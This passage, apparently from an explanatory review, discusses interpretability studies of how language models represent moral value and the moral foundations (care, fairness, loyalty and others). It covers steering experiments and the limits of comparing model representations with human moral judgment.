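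To test the cause, the researchers averaged a model's internal activity separately for good acts and for bad acts. The difference between the two averages gives a *direction* that represents moral value. While the model rated each sentence, they reversed the sentence's position along this direction. This raised the correlation between the smaller Qwen model's economic ratings and actual prices from 0.20 to as much as 0.55, and made its grammar ratings more accurate. Moral information had therefore been interfering with the other ratings. Removing the direction did not work reliably, and the researchers don't know why.

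### Directions for kinds of moral concern

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for separate directions for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. These are the five concerns of *moral foundations theory*, an influential account of human morality. The researchers derived each direction from short scenarios in 14 models, then tested it on Reddit posts that people had labelled by concern.

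Every direction distinguished posts about its concern from a baseline of posts about ordinary social norms, even in base models, so post-training can't have created the directions. But the distinction was often weak. In the worst case, a post labelled with the concern scored higher than a baseline post only slightly more than 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the best case was about 70%. These figures come from the layer where each direction worked best. They show some correspondence with how people classify moral language, but are much too weak to support the paper's claim that models encode moral concepts in a way "isomorphic to human judgment".

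Adding the direction for a concern to a model's internal activity changed the model's answers to a questionnaire about that concern. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern, the answers changed roughly in proportion to the amount added. Some directions also shifted answers about political ideology, which makes it less likely that they only affected how the model responds to one questionnaire's wording. These results show that a direction can change answers, but not that the model relies on it when nothing is added. Testing that would require removing the direction and checking whether the model's ordinary verdicts change.

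These results are compatible with the study of attention heads, because a model may represent care and loyalty differently and still use the same general mechanism to turn either one into a verdict.

None of the three studies took comparable measurements inside people's brains. They compare models with people's labels and ratings, or use people to check the test phrases. Yu and colleagues cite brain-imaging research in which different moral concerns produced overlapping but distinguishable patterns of activity. This seems similar to what they found in models, but many different mechanisms could produce such patterns, and imaging doesn't include an intervention like switching off ten attention heads. A closer comparison would take the method Qian and colleagues used on monkeys and image-recognition networks and apply it to people and language models judging the same moral cases.
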